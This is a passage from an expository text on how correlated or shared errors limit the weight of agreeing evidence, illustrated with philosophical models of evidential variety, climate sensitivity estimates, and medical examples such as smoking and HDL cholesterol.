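Most real sources lie between these extremes. Take n measurements of one quantity whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and suppose that the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their average is

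σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

The average of k independent measurements would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

As n grows, k approaches 1/c but never exceeds it, because k ≤ 1/c is equivalent to nc ≤ 1 + (n − 1)c, which holds whenever c is at most 1. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is 5, and five sources count as 2.8, ten as 3.6 and a hundred as 4.8.

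In the earlier example of ten distance ladders, the shared calibration error makes up 31% of each ladder's variance, so c is 0.31 and the ten ladders count as about 2.7 independent ones.

The formula also holds exactly for likelihood ratios if the errors are normally distributed and all the measurements give the same reading. The combined ratio is then the ratio for one report raised to the power k. The table shows the result for the three reports above and the limit that the odds would approach with more reports of the same kind.

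| Correlation of errors | Three reports count as | Final odds | Limit with ever more reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 to 1 | none |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

This is only a rough guide for yes-or-no reports. The larger difficulty is that using it requires knowing the correlation c, and a small error in c matters a great deal when there are many sources. A hundred sources assumed to be uncorrelated count as only 17 independent sources if their correlation is actually 0.05.

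### When one instrument beats two

The formula also assumes that scientists know how large each instrument's errors tend to be. Often they do not, and then agreement between two reports is evidence about both whether the hypothesis is true and whether the instruments work.

According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind, other things being equal. In the early 1990s, some Bayesian philosophers claimed to have proved it. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), Bovens and Hartmann described a simple model in which the thesis sometimes fails. They developed the model further in a book the next year.

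In their model an instrument is either fully reliable, with probability r, or useless. A reliable instrument's reports are always correct. A useless one gives a positive report with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true, and each of its reports is independent of the others. In a simplified example, the instrument tests the hypothesis directly, r and a are both 0.2, and there are 1,000 cases in which the hypothesis is true and 1,000 in which it is false.

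Suppose one instrument gives both reports. In 200 of the 1,000 true cases it is reliable, and both reports are positive. In the other 800 its reports are random, and both are positive 4% of the time, which adds 32 double positives for a total of 232. In the false cases a reliable instrument never gives a positive report, so the only double positives are 32 from random reports. The likelihood ratio is 232/32, or 7.25.

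An instrument gives a positive report in 36% of cases where the hypothesis is true (20% because it is reliable, 16% by guessing) and in 16% of cases where the hypothesis is false. If two separate instruments give one report each, both reports are positive in about 130 of every 1,000 true cases and 26 of every 1,000 false ones, so the likelihood ratio is (0.36/0.16)², or about 5.1.

Separate instruments do protect against error, as intuition suggests, producing 26 false agreements instead of 32. But they also produce far fewer true agreements, because each instrument must either be reliable or give the right report by chance. With a single instrument, a second positive report is also good evidence that the instrument works. If the hypothesis starts at even odds, the first positive report raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 20% to 38%. A second positive from the same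 instrument raises that probability to 76%, while one from another instrument raises the first instrument's probability to only 46%.

Bovens and Hartmann prove that two instruments are better exactly when

1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) > 0.

The thesis always holds if either r or a is at least one half. It fails only when the instruments are probably useless and a useless one rarely gives a positive report, which covers about 15% of the possible combinations of r and a. Nobody knows how often real instruments fall in that range.

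They also examined instruments whose reliability depends on a theory, as two of Perrin's methods depended on his assumption about the energy of the grains. Suppose this assumption has an 80% chance of being true if molecules exist and a 20% chance if they do not, and that if it is false, the method still gives a positive result 20% of the time. Someone who is initially 10% sure that molecules exist should be 37% sure after one positive result. If the assumption were just as probable overall but its truth did not depend on whether molecules exist, the same result would raise their confidence to only 23%.

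A sceptic can benefit when the instrument and the hypothesis depend on related theories, because one result supports both. For someone already 90% sure of the hypothesis, an unrelated assumption is slightly better, because a positive result then raises their confidence to 99.3% instead of 97.9%. If molecules did not exist, the related assumption would probably be false as well, and the method would then be more likely to give a positive result by chance.

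### Guesses and biases

The result comparing one instrument with two depends heavily on how a useless instrument is assumed to behave. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, such an instrument produces each report at random, so a run of positives is a sign that the instrument is not useless. But a badly calibrated scale errs in the same direction every time, as Youden warned.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) therefore treated an unreliable source as biased, meaning that it gives only positive reports or only negative ones. With the same numbers as before, one positive report has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A second positive report from the same instrument adds nothing, because a reliable instrument and a positively biased one would both give the same result again. A positive report from a separate instrument still raises the ratio to 5.1. With this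 one change, positive reports from two fully separate sources always support the hypothesis more strongly than positive reports from one shared source.

The thesis can still fail in another way, because evidence can vary in what is tested as well as in who tests it. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier give numbers that would fit a laboratory testing a patient's blood for a disease. The patient initially has a 50% chance of having the disease. Two markers each occur, independently, in 33% of sick people and 1% of healthy people. The laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable, an 8% chance of reporting every sample as positive and a 17% chance of reporting every sample as negative.

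A positive report on the first marker raises the probability of disease to 79%. If the same laboratory then reports the second marker as positive, the probability falls to 67%. Even among sick patients, only 11% have both markers, so the second positive report suggests that the laboratory is biased and reports every marker as positive. The probability of such a bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. The table applies the same numbers to two independent laboratories.

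| | Both reports on the same marker | Reports on different markers |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 79% | 67% |
| Two laboratories | 94% | 93% |

Using a second laboratory raises the probability a great deal in both columns. Using a second marker lowers it, though very little once the laboratories are separate. A second marker can lower the probability only when the markers are absent from healthy people more reliably than they are present in sick ones. Such markers are common. A review of medical screening tests that Claveau and Grenier cite found more tests of this kind than of the opposite kind. If each marker instead occurred in 99% of sick people and 33% of healthy ones, two positive reports from one laboratory would give a probability of 71% with the same marker and 83% with different markers.

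Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. In their model, testing one consequence twice is better than testing two different ones in 28% of all possible combinations of values when the tests share a source, and in 18% when the sources are separate. They caution that these shares are not probabilities.

### Partly independent sources

Real sources are seldom fully independent or fully dependent. Two teams may use different apparatus but share background assumptions, for example. Claveau found that making two sources slightly more independent can reduce how much their agreement confirms a hypothesis, but in his model this happens only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. When Claveau and Grenier added separate testable consequences, they found the same effect even among sources that are probably reliable.

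There are good reasons to doubt that second finding. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent in two ways, and a calculation shows that it can give impossible results. Suppose that each of two sources is reliable with probability 90%, negatively biased with probability 9.9% and positively biased with probability 0.1%. Halfway between full dependence and full independence, Claveau and Grenier's formula gives a probability of about −1% that the first source is reliable and the second positively biased. The most striking reversals they report come from sources much like these, so the formula may have produced some of those reversals. The laboratory table is not affected, because it compares only full sharing with full independence.

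Landes's earlier paper *Variety of Evidence* (2018) defines variety by entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. On this definition, the thesis holds in many of his models, including some that also cover conflicting evidence, but it fails in certain cases.

### Sources that are biased but still informative

Neither kind of useless instrument responds to the truth at all, and the reliable instruments never make a mistake. Osimani and Landes (2021) drop both assumptions in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. Their reliable instruments make random errors, and their biased ones lean towards positive reports but do not always give them.

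Suppose a research group testing a drug has a 20% chance of being biased towards its sponsor. An unbiased group reports a benefit with probability 80% if the drug works and 5% if it does not, a likelihood ratio of 16. A biased group always reports a benefit if the drug works and does so half the time if it does not, a ratio of only 2. One positive study then has a likelihood ratio of 6. A second positive study raises the combined ratio to 36 if it comes from a separate group with the same chance of bias, but to only about 14 if it comes from the same group.

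Repetition would be the better strategy here only if a biased group's positive reports were stronger evidence than an unbiased group's. The biased group's false-positive rate would have to be below 6.25%, since 100/6.25 is 16. *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes's summary of this work, adds that the prior chance of bias does not affect which strategy is better. It would be unusual for a sponsor's influence to make results more informative, and Osimani and Landes find that the thesis holds in most realistic cases, in which biased instruments are very biased.

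Their model also deals better with results that are too good to be true. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with r and a at 0.2, ten positive reports have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.4 million if they come from one instrument and about 3,300 if they come from separate instruments, yet few scientists would prefer the single instrument. In the drug example, an unbiased group would get ten positive results out of ten only 11% of the time, even if the drug worked. So if the drug does work, a perfect record raises the probability that the group is biased from 20% to 70%.

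For most scientific questions, this last model is the most realistic of the three. The main danger in repeating a measurement is repeating its error, as happened with the faulty dates of the magnetic reversals, and a model that treats every error as independent omits that danger. The exceptions matter more when scientists choose what to test. If they can test only a rare consequence of a hypothesis, they may learn more if a second laboratory confirms it than if the first looks for another consequence.

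### Different mechanisms are not enough

To use any of these models, a scientist has to judge whether two lines of evidence are independent. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017), Stegenga and Menon distinguish two kinds of independence. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories, which a scientist can judge by looking at how they work. Probabilistic independence concerns how the results bear on each other's probabilities. Stegenga and Menon argue that ontic independence is not enough to justify an argument from robustness.

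An invented example shows how the two can differ. A disease usually produces only one of two substances in the blood. A chemical test detects the first substance, and a genetic test detects the second. Among sick people, 45% have only the first substance, 45% have only the second, 5% have both and 5% have neither. Among healthy people, 10% have a harmless condition that produces both substances, and the rest have neither. Both tests are perfectly accurate and share no equipment, materials or theory.

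Each substance occurs in 50% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, so a positive test for either has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the probability of disease from 50% to 83%. A doctor who treated the tests as conditionally independent would multiply the ratios and be 96% sure after two positives. But the substances occur together in 5% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones, so two positives have a likelihood ratio of one half and lower the probability of disease from 50% to 33%.

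The doctor could not have detected the dependence from the tests themselves, because it lies in how the body produces the substances. Two methods that work by different mechanisms are less likely to share an error in the apparatus, but a rival cause outside the apparatus could still produce both results.

### Ruling out rival explanations

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach argues that philosophers should stop defining variety by independence and look at rival explanations instead. His main example is the research on Brownian motion that preceded Perrin's.

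In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He first excluded currents and evaporation. The grains were unusually large and cylindrical, so he wondered whether their shape was responsible. But when he tried pollen from other plants, its particles moved too. The cause could still have been a sexual drive in pollen or some vital force in organic matter. Brown then ground up minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and their particles also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting, and the motion persisted.

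These experiments were far from independent. They shared most of their equipment and conditions, so a fault that misled Brown in one would probably have misled him in the next. The results were not conditionally independent either. If molecules were not the cause, a force in pollen might have been, and then movement in one kind of pollen would make movement in another more likely. The second kind of pollen was still worth trying, because it ruled out the shape of the *Clarkia* grains as the cause.

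Schupbach therefore proposes that a new method counts as different if the favoured hypothesis would explain well why it gave the same result again, if it did, and some rival that has survived so far would explain well why it did not, if it did not. The methods may otherwise be almost identical. The rival does not have to contradict the favoured hypothesis. For example, a vital force and moving molecules could both push a grain, but once molecules explain the motion, the motion gives no reason to believe in the force.

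To make "explain well" precise, he uses a measure that he and Jan Sprenger proposed in 2011. The power of a hypothesis h to explain a result e is

[P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)].

This runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 if the result makes no difference to the probability of the hypothesis.

The mesosome shows how the test works. Suppose a microscopist in the 1960s thinks the folded membranes are equally likely to be real or to be caused by the chemical fixative. She considers applying a new stain to some fixed cells. Under either explanation, she has a 90% chance of seeing folds, so the probability that they are real stays at 50% whatever she sees. Both explanations have a power of 0, and the experiment fails the test.

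She could instead freeze the cells without a fixative. She has a 90% chance of seeing the folds if they are real and a 10% chance if the fixative causes them. The probability that they are real will then be 90% if she sees them and 10% if she does not. The hypothesis that the folds are real explains seeing them with a power of (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.8, and the hypothesis that the fixative causes them explains not seeing them equally well. This experiment passes, and she can work that out before doing it. The actual results from frozen cells favoured the fixative hypothesis.

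The test also works in the example of the two blood substances. After the first positive result, the harmless condition remains as the rival explanation to the disease. A second positive is expected if the patient has the harmless condition, whereas a negative is usual if the patient has the disease. The second blood test can therefore distinguish the two, but a positive result supports the harmless condition.

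Schupbach's account is compatible with Bayes' rule. In his sense, an experiment separates two explanations when its result is much more probable on one than on the other, which means the result has a strong likelihood ratio between them. His contribution is to identify the comparison that matters, which is between the hypothesis and each particular rival. "The hypothesis is false" covers many different rivals, and reports that look correlated when these are lumped together may each eliminate a different one.

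He applies the test to models as well as experiments. With models, each suspect simplification is a rival explanation of why they agree. But scientists can apply the test only to rivals that somebody has thought of, so each new model of group selection could have passed it even though it shared unnoticed assumptions with the others.

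## Converging evidence in climate science and medicine

Climate scientists often run many models and report where the models agree, so unnoticed shared assumptions are a practical problem for them. In *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) found 118 articles in six leading climate journals that cited agreement between models as a reason for confidence. They argued that agreement confirms nothing unless the models are independent, and that climate scientists had rarely examined whether they were.

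A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, typically 100 to 300 km wide, and solves the equations for the movement of air, water and energy between them. Clouds are much smaller than a box, so modellers add simplified rules, called parameterisations, that estimate their average effect. These rules differ between models, but modellers also borrow them from each other.

In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how similar their simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall were. Models from the same institution were similar, as were models that used versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. In *Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that the next generation of models matched observations better, but that most were still closely tied to their predecessors.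 In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma and colleagues (2022) reported that this dependence increased in the generation after that, partly because modelling centres contributed more runs of the same model.

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated that an ensemble of 24 models was equivalent to roughly eight independent ones. Even weak correlation between errors can cause this reduction. By the effective-number formula, an average correlation of 0.09 is enough to reduce 24 models to eight. They also found similarities across all the models, including those from different centres, so keeping one model per centre would not make the remaining models independent.

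### Lloyd and Parker on what agreement supports

The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd thinks that agreement among climate models can still be good evidence for a claim about causes. *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2014) uses simulations of the twentieth century that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) compared in 2007. In 58 simulations with 14 models, greenhouse gases rose as they did in reality, and the average warming matched the observed rise of about 0.8 °C. In another 19 simulations, with five models, only natural causes such as volcanoes varied. These also agreed with each other, but they were cooler than observed.

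The first group therefore stood out for matching the observations, rather than for agreement among its models. The match included the pattern of warming across the globe and at different heights in the atmosphere. Lloyd also cites laboratory experiments since John Tyndall's in the mid-nineteenth century, which have shown that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and separate observations that support many of the models' differing parameterisations. She concludes that the models' success supports the part they share, the warming effect of greenhouse gases. Because this argument concerns something the models have in common, it does not need them to be as independent as Perrin's methods.

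In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) asked when agreement among models about the future would show that a hypothesis is probably true, or justify much more confidence in it. One sufficient condition is that at least one model in the ensemble is probably right about the hypothesis. Another is that the models are much more likely to agree on the hypothesis if it is true than if it is false. She found no good argument that present ensembles meet either condition. Modelling centres contribute whatever models they have, and nobody chooses the set to cover the plausible ways of representing the climate.

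Lloyd and Parker can both be right, as Gluck argues in *Robustness of climate models*. In an invented example, two models both reproduce a past warming of 0.8 °C. In the first, human activity has added 1.6 watts of heating per square metre, and each watt warms the planet by 0.5 °C. In the second, pollution particles have offset more of the greenhouse effect, so the net heating is only 1.0 watt, but each watt causes 0.8 °C of warming. If the heating then rises by a further 4 watts, the first model eventually warms by 2.0 °C and the second by 3.2 °C. Reproducing the past warming supports the models' shared claim that greenhouse gases cause warming, but doesn't show how much warming to expect.

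This is a problem because scientists do not know exactly how much pollution particles, or aerosols, have cooled the Earth, and modellers may have preferred values that gave the right twentieth-century warming. Dethier accepts that the models' agreement about the future is weak evidence and suggests that climate scientists use the models in more informative ways.

### Three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

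One alternative is to use models mainly to interpret observations. The best-known attempt concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and in 2013 the IPCC gave the same range. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) tried to narrow that range in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*.

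Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it sheds the extra heat. If λ is the change in the net heat flow into the Earth for each degree of warming, the sensitivity is

S = −4.0 / λ.

λ is negative, because a warmer planet loses more heat. It is the sum of several feedbacks. The largest is the extra heat that any warmer body radiates, and others come from water vapour, clouds and melting ice.

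Sherwood and colleagues used three lines of evidence. The first was the physics of individual feedbacks, studied through observations of present-day weather and climate and detailed models of processes such as cloud formation. The second was the warming since the nineteenth century, compared with the heating that caused it. The third was the climate of the distant past. The Earth was 3 to 7 °C colder than in recent pre-industrial times at the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and 1 to 5 °C warmer about 3 million years ago.

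They estimated how probable each body of evidence would be for every possible value of λ, and multiplied the results, as one multiplies likelihood ratios. In a simplified calculation, they approximated the first line of evidence as a bell curve centred on a λ of −1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and the second as a bell curve centred on −1.07, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Multiplying the two curves gives a third, centred on −1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.34. A λ of −1.21 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 3.3 °C.

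The calculation also shows why high sensitivities are hard to rule out. Moving λ from −1.30 by one standard deviation in either direction changes the sensitivity from 3.1 °C to 2.3 °C or 4.7 °C, so an error of the same size in λ raises the sensitivity twice as much as it lowers it.

The three lines of evidence can be consistent even if they give different ranges. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of one line showing that the sensitivity is above 3 °C and another putting it between 0 and 4 °C, which together imply a value between 3 and 4 °C. The ice age and the historical record combine in a somewhat similar way, since the ice age is the best evidence against high values and the historical record is the best evidence against low ones.

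The combined result was a 66% chance that the sensitivity is between 2.6 and 3.9 °C. The table shows this result and how it changed when each line of evidence was left out or when a different prior, the set of probabilities assigned before considering the evidence, was used. The main calculation's prior treated all strengths of each feedback as equally probable, while the alternative treated all sensitivities up to 20 °C as equally probable.

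| Evidence used | Median (°C) | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three lines | 3.1 | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Without physical processes | 3.1 | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without the historical record | 2.9 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without past climates | 3.3 | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| All three, alternative prior | 3.5 | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Alternative prior, without physical processes | 3.7 | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

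The case against a climate sensitivity below 2 °C holds whichever line of evidence is removed. The upper limit is less secure because it depends on the prior and rises considerably without the evidence from past climates. Almost all of the improvement on the old range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C came from raising the lower end.

### How independent were the three lines?

Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to help interpret all three lines of evidence, so a mistake in the models could have affected all of them. They looked for specific errors of this kind and asked whether each would raise or lower the estimates.

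Some errors shared between lines of evidence partly cancel. For example, if doubling carbon dioxide traps more heat than scientists think, the estimate of climate sensitivity from the historical record is too high. Aerosols oppose the heating from carbon dioxide, so a stronger carbon dioxide effect would increase the net heating by an even larger proportion, and the observed warming would be a weaker response to it. The same error makes the estimate from past climates too low, because other causes of change reinforced carbon dioxide in those periods. Sherwood and colleagues ignored errors that offset each other, since this could only make their range too wide.

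Sherwood and colleagues identified one serious possible error that would bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. The amount of heat the Earth loses depends on where it warms as well as how much. In recent decades the warm parts of the tropical oceans have warmed more than models predict, which favours clouds that reflect sunlight. Sherwood and colleagues assumed that this pattern is mostly temporary and corrected the historical estimate upwards. If the pattern is a lasting response to carbon dioxide, both the historical and the physical evidence overestimate climate sensitivity.

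To test this, they assumed that half of the variance in the correction came from an error that both lines share. The 90% range based on only those two lines widened from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C. The effect is small because each line has larger errors of its own. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.18 between the two lines' errors, so together the lines provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent lines.

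Leaving out a whole line of evidence is a stricter test, because it also removes any dependence between that line and the others, including kinds nobody has thought of. The test can't detect an error that all three lines share. Sherwood and colleagues considered a large, unknown cloud feedback and argued that it would have shown up in the historical record or in past climates unless a second unexpected effect hid it.

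Meanwhile, the range of climate sensitivities across models had widened from 2.1–4.7 °C in one generation to 1.8–5.6 °C in the next. Sherwood and colleagues did not use this spread as evidence, so the new models did little to change their result.

### A different answer from the same three lines

The assessment strongly influenced the IPCC's 2021 report, which raised the lower end of the likely range from 1.5 to 2.5 °C and put the upper end at 4.0 °C (Karlsen, 2023). Nicholas Lewis, an independent British researcher, then reworked the assessment's calculation using the same three lines of evidence. He obtained a median of 2.16 °C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 °C (Lewis, 2022). This range barely overlaps with the assessment's.

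He recalculated some of the likelihoods, arguing that Sherwood and colleagues had used an unsound method, and replaced their prior with one derived mathematically. He also revised many of the inputs, partly with newer data. The error he identified in the likelihoods had made high sensitivities look less probable than they should, so correcting it would not lower the estimate. His lower figure must come largely from the revised inputs, which are matters of scientific judgement.

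Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest criticised Lewis's analysis in 2024 and questioned whether anyone had narrowed the uncertainty since 2020. In a peer-reviewed comment published in 2025, Lewis replied that, contrary to their claim, he had not used the historical evidence to rule out a high sensitivity, and that the errors he had corrected were real.

The dispute shows a limit of the leave-one-out test. Removing any one line of evidence moved the median by at most 0.2 °C, but using different judgements for all three moved it by almost 1 °C. Each line involves dozens of choices about data and corrections, and one team's choices may push all three estimates in the same direction. Lewis's choices may do the same, so his result is better evidence that the published ranges are too narrow than that the sensitivity is close to 2 °C.

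Later work has changed the estimate less. Sherwood and colleagues had not accounted for the pattern of cooling in the last ice age. In 2024, Vincent Cooper and colleagues found that ice sheets had concentrated this cooling where it had an unusually large effect on clouds, so the ice age implies a lower sensitivity to carbon dioxide than previously thought. Combining this correction with the other evidence gave a median of 2.9 °C and a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5 °C. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, still describe the range of estimates as large.

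### Triangulation in medicine

Climate scientists cannot test their conclusions by doubling the carbon dioxide on a second Earth. Medical researchers can sometimes run a randomised trial, and they have found that a conclusion can be wrong even when a large amount of evidence agrees on it.

Many epidemiologists now recommend triangulation, the deliberate use of methods whose expected biases differ. In 2016, Debbie Lawlor, Kate Tilling and George Davey Smith wrote that researchers using it should address the same causal question with at least two approaches whose main biases are unrelated, and should state in advance the likely direction of each bias. Ideally, at least two of the approaches should be biased in opposite directions.

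The direction of each study's bias determines what researchers can learn from comparing the results. Suppose one study finds that a habit lowers the risk of a disease by 30% and another finds 15%. If the first method probably exaggerates the benefit and the second probably understates it, the true figure probably lies between the two. If both exaggerate it, the true figure could be anything below 15%, including zero, even if the two studies agreed more closely.

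Marcus Munafò and George Davey Smith argued in 2018 that science needs triangulation as well as replication, because exact replications repeat any bias in a study's design.

Research on breastfeeding shows how the method works. In Britain, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, and their children tend to be healthier for other reasons. In the Brazilian city of Pelotas, breastfeeding had little connection with income. In 2011 Marie-Jo Brion and colleagues compared children from the two places. Breastfed British children had lower blood pressure, lower body mass index and higher IQ scores. In Pelotas, only the difference in IQ was clear. This suggests that family background explains the British differences in blood pressure and body mass index, but not the difference in IQ. A large trial in Belarus that randomly assigned hospitals to promote breastfeeding found the same pattern.

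### Smoking and lung cancer

The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer came from methods that could each have been wrong, but for different reasons.

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 similar men who were in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of having smoked were 14 times as high among those with lung cancer. Patients who knew that they had lung disease might have exaggerated their smoking, or interviewers might have pressed them harder. But some patients who were thought to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and their smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group. Some men in the comparison group also had illnesses that smoking causes, which would have made the difference look smaller.

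To avoid the problem of memory, Doll and Hill next asked healthy people about their smoking. They wrote to British doctors in 1951, and researchers spent 50 years following the 34,439 men who took part. Lung cancer killed 0.17 per 1,000 lifelong non-smokers each year and 2.49 per 1,000 current smokers, about 15 times the rate. Among those who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, the rate was 4.17 per 1,000.

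Both studies were open to another objection. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both a desire to smoke and a tendency to lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong such a factor would have to be. Suppose that a proportion p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry it, that it multiplies the risk of cancer by R, and that smoking itself is harmless. Smokers then have a risk that is

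(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1))

times that of non-smokers. When the factor is commoner among smokers, this can never exceed p₁/p₀, however large R is. To explain a fifteenfold difference, the gene would have to be at least 15 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found anything like it.

Identical twins provide a more direct test because they have the same genes. In a 2017 study of Nordic twins, Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues found that in identical pairs where only one twin smoked, the smoker was about five times as likely to develop lung cancer as the other twin. There were few such pairs, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 14, but it would be 1 if Fisher's explanation were correct.

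Laboratory evidence did not depend on any of these comparisons. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that 44% of mice developed cancer after the researchers repeatedly painted them with cigarette tar. Mouse skin is a poor substitute for a human lung, but the results could not be biased by differences between people who choose to smoke and those who don't, or by smokers misremembering how much they smoked.

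Much later, genetics provided evidence that was unavailable to Fisher. In 2008 several groups found that a common variant in a gene for a nicotine receptor is linked both to heavier smoking and to lung cancer. Each copy adds about one cigarette a day among smokers and raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30%. That increase seemed too large for one extra cigarette a day to explain, and some researchers suspected that the variant also harmed the lungs directly. In 2012 Munafò and colleagues measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Carriers had more of it than their cigarette counts suggested, apparently because they inhaled more from each cigarette. The extra exposure was about enough to account for the extra cancer.

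### HDL cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. High levels of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol cause heart disease. People with high levels of high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol have less heart disease than others, and HDL particles can carry cholesterol away from the arteries. Many doctors therefore believed that raising HDL would protect the heart.

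The observational evidence on HDL cholesterol was extensive and consistent. In 2009 the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration pooled 68 long-term studies with 302,430 participants. People whose HDL cholesterol was 15 mg per decilitre higher had a 22% lower rate of coronary heart disease, after adjustment for other risk factors.

But all 68 studies had the same weakness. People with low HDL also tend to be heavier, less active and more likely to have diabetes, and to have higher levels of harmful fats in their blood. Researchers can adjust for these differences only as well as they can measure them. The association was also much weaker than the one with smoking. By Cornfield's rule, a hidden cause of heart disease could produce a difference of 22% if it were only about 1.3 times as common among people with low HDL.

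Genetic studies are less vulnerable to this problem. People inherit their genetic variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises HDL should have little connection with diet or exercise. If HDL protects the heart, people with the variant should have fewer heart attacks. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, can mislead if the variant affects the heart other than through HDL.

In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that about 2.6% of people carry and that raises HDL cholesterol without much effect on other blood fats. From observational studies, they expected carriers to have 13% lower odds of a heart attack. In almost 21,000 patients and 95,000 controls, carriers' odds were 1% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to 11% higher.

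They then combined 14 variants that affect HDL, and did the same for LDL to check the method. The table gives the odds ratio for a heart attack per one standard deviation increase in HDL or LDL.

| | Observational studies | Genetic variants |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

The method clearly detected the harm from LDL, so its failure to find a benefit from HDL was informative. The larger genetic effect for LDL makes sense, because the variants act for a lifetime.

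Drug companies had meanwhile tested the idea directly. The trials below compared drugs that raise HDL cholesterol with a placebo, mostly in patients also taking statins to lower LDL.

| Drug and year of results | Patients | Rise in HDL | Rate of major heart or vascular events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, 2007 | 15,067 | 72% | 25% higher |
| Dalcetrapib, 2012 | 15,871 | 31–40% | 4% higher (not significant) |
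| Niacin with laropiprant, 2014 | 25,673 | about 14% | 4% lower (not significant) |
| Evacetrapib, 2017 | 12,092 | 133% | 1% higher (not significant) |
| Anacetrapib, 2017 | 30,449 | 104% | 9% lower |

No single trial was decisive. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, and this side effect could have hidden a real benefit from raising HDL. That explanation became less plausible as drugs without the same side effect also failed. The genetic studies did not involve drugs at all, so drug side effects could not explain their results.

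Anacetrapib prevented some heart attacks, but probably not by raising HDL. The drug raised HDL cholesterol by 43 mg per decilitre. If the observational association were causal and acted within a few years, this increase should have cut the rate of heart disease by about half, since 0.78^(43/15) is 0.49. The drug also lowered LDL and similar forms of cholesterol, and the researchers found that this was enough to explain the 9% reduction.

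The genetic studies and the trials give little support to the claim that raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart disease. Another observational study with the same design as the previous 68 could not have exposed this problem. HDL particles may still protect the arteries in some way that their cholesterol content does not measure.

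## How often published findings survive a change of method or data

Cholesterol researchers turned to genetics and drug trials and learned how much their conclusion depended on one study design. An easier test for a single study is to keep the question and the data and change only the analysis.

An analyst who already has the data must still decide which records to exclude, how to measure each concept, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. A published paper usually reports one set of choices, perhaps with a few checks. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* warns that researchers can benefit from this freedom. If they analyse a small dataset in enough ways, they can often find a surprising, statistically significant result. Statistical significance usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.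 Such surprising results are easy to publish but hard to replicate.

### Running every reasonable analysis

In 2016 Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which one team reports all the reasonable analyses instead of one. The team goes through four steps:

1. List every decision in the analysis and the defensible options for each.
2. Combine the options in every way that makes sense.
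3. Run the analysis for each combination.
4. Report all the results and find out which decisions change them.

Suppose economists want to know whether a training course raises earnings. They consider three rules for handling extreme values, two measures of earnings, four sets of control variables and two statistical models, which makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 48 analyses. In 42 of them, the course raises earnings. The other six all combine annual earnings with one set of controls, so the economists only have to argue about whether that combination is appropriate.

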